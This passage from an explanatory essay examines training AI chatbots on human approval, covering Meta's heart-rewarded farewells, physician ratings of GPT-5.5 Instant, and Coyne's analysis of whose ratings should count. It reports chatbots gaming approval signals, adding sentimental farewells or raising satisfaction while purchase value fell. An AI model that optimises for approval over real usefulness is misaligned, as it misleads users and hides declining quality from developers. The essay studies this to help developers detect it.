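Users of Meta's chatbot often gave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation. When training gave hearts too much weight, the chatbot began to add repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Experts have weaknesses too. Physicians may favour a cautious tone and familiar terminology, even in an answer that a frightened patient can't follow. OpenAI reports that physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than answers written by other physicians with unlimited time and internet access. The model's answers may well have been better, but physicians had also helped OpenAI define a good answer, so the model may have learned to write in a way physicians like. Comparing how well patients understood the two sets of answers, and what they did next, would help settle this.

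A developer therefore needs at least one measure that plays no part in training. In simulations by Liang and colleagues, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while the real value of users' purchases fell. Anyone tracking only satisfaction would have thought the chatbot was improving. The separate measure could be how often medical answers contain errors that a pharmacist can verify, or how users rate advice a month later. If approval rises while this measure worsens, the developer should reduce the weight on approval.

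### Who should decide

A developer who can predict what each group will approve of still has to decide whose approval should count. Han and colleagues argue that an assistant should serve its users, whose priorities may differ from those of trained annotators. Users know whether they want a short answer or a cheerful one. Experts can mistake the habits of their profession for quality. If a small panel of them trains an assistant for hundreds of millions of people, the panel's taste will affect many more people than any wine critic's does.

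Relying on experts becomes paternalistic when they replace the user's aim with their own, for example by marking down a sentimental poem that someone wanted for a grandmother's birthday. A pharmacist who tells someone whether two medicines are safe together isn't being paternalistic, because that person wants the true answer. Users' later judgments can help distinguish the two cases. The shoppers who lowered their ratings did so because the product lacked something they had asked for, not because an expert had imposed a taste on them.

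Users' votes aren't a democratic mandate either. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, who can apply the developer's own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about a fact or about public opinion, or decide with some authority on behalf of the public. Coyne argues that the last role requires a random or representative group, and the users who tap a heart to like a response aren't such a group.

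The role also determines how to treat raters who disagree. OpenAI said it was aligning its 2022 model InstructGPT with its researchers' preferences, so it was consistent in favouring raters who agreed with them. But a developer who wants to represent the public defeats that purpose by removing people for holding unusual views.

Coyne recommends that developers choose an assistant's tone themselves, ask people with relevant knowledge about medication doses, and consult community standards about offensive language. For politically controversial questions, such as whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election, Coyne favours input from a representative group. This is the most debatable recommendation, because who won is a fact that a majority could vote to withhold. Developers could instead ask the public which topics need particular care, and ask experts to check what the assistant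 says about them.

Coyne also warns that companies can use raters to appear less responsible for harm than they are. A company remains responsible for what its assistant says if it chooses the raters, writes their instructions and decides how much their approval counts.
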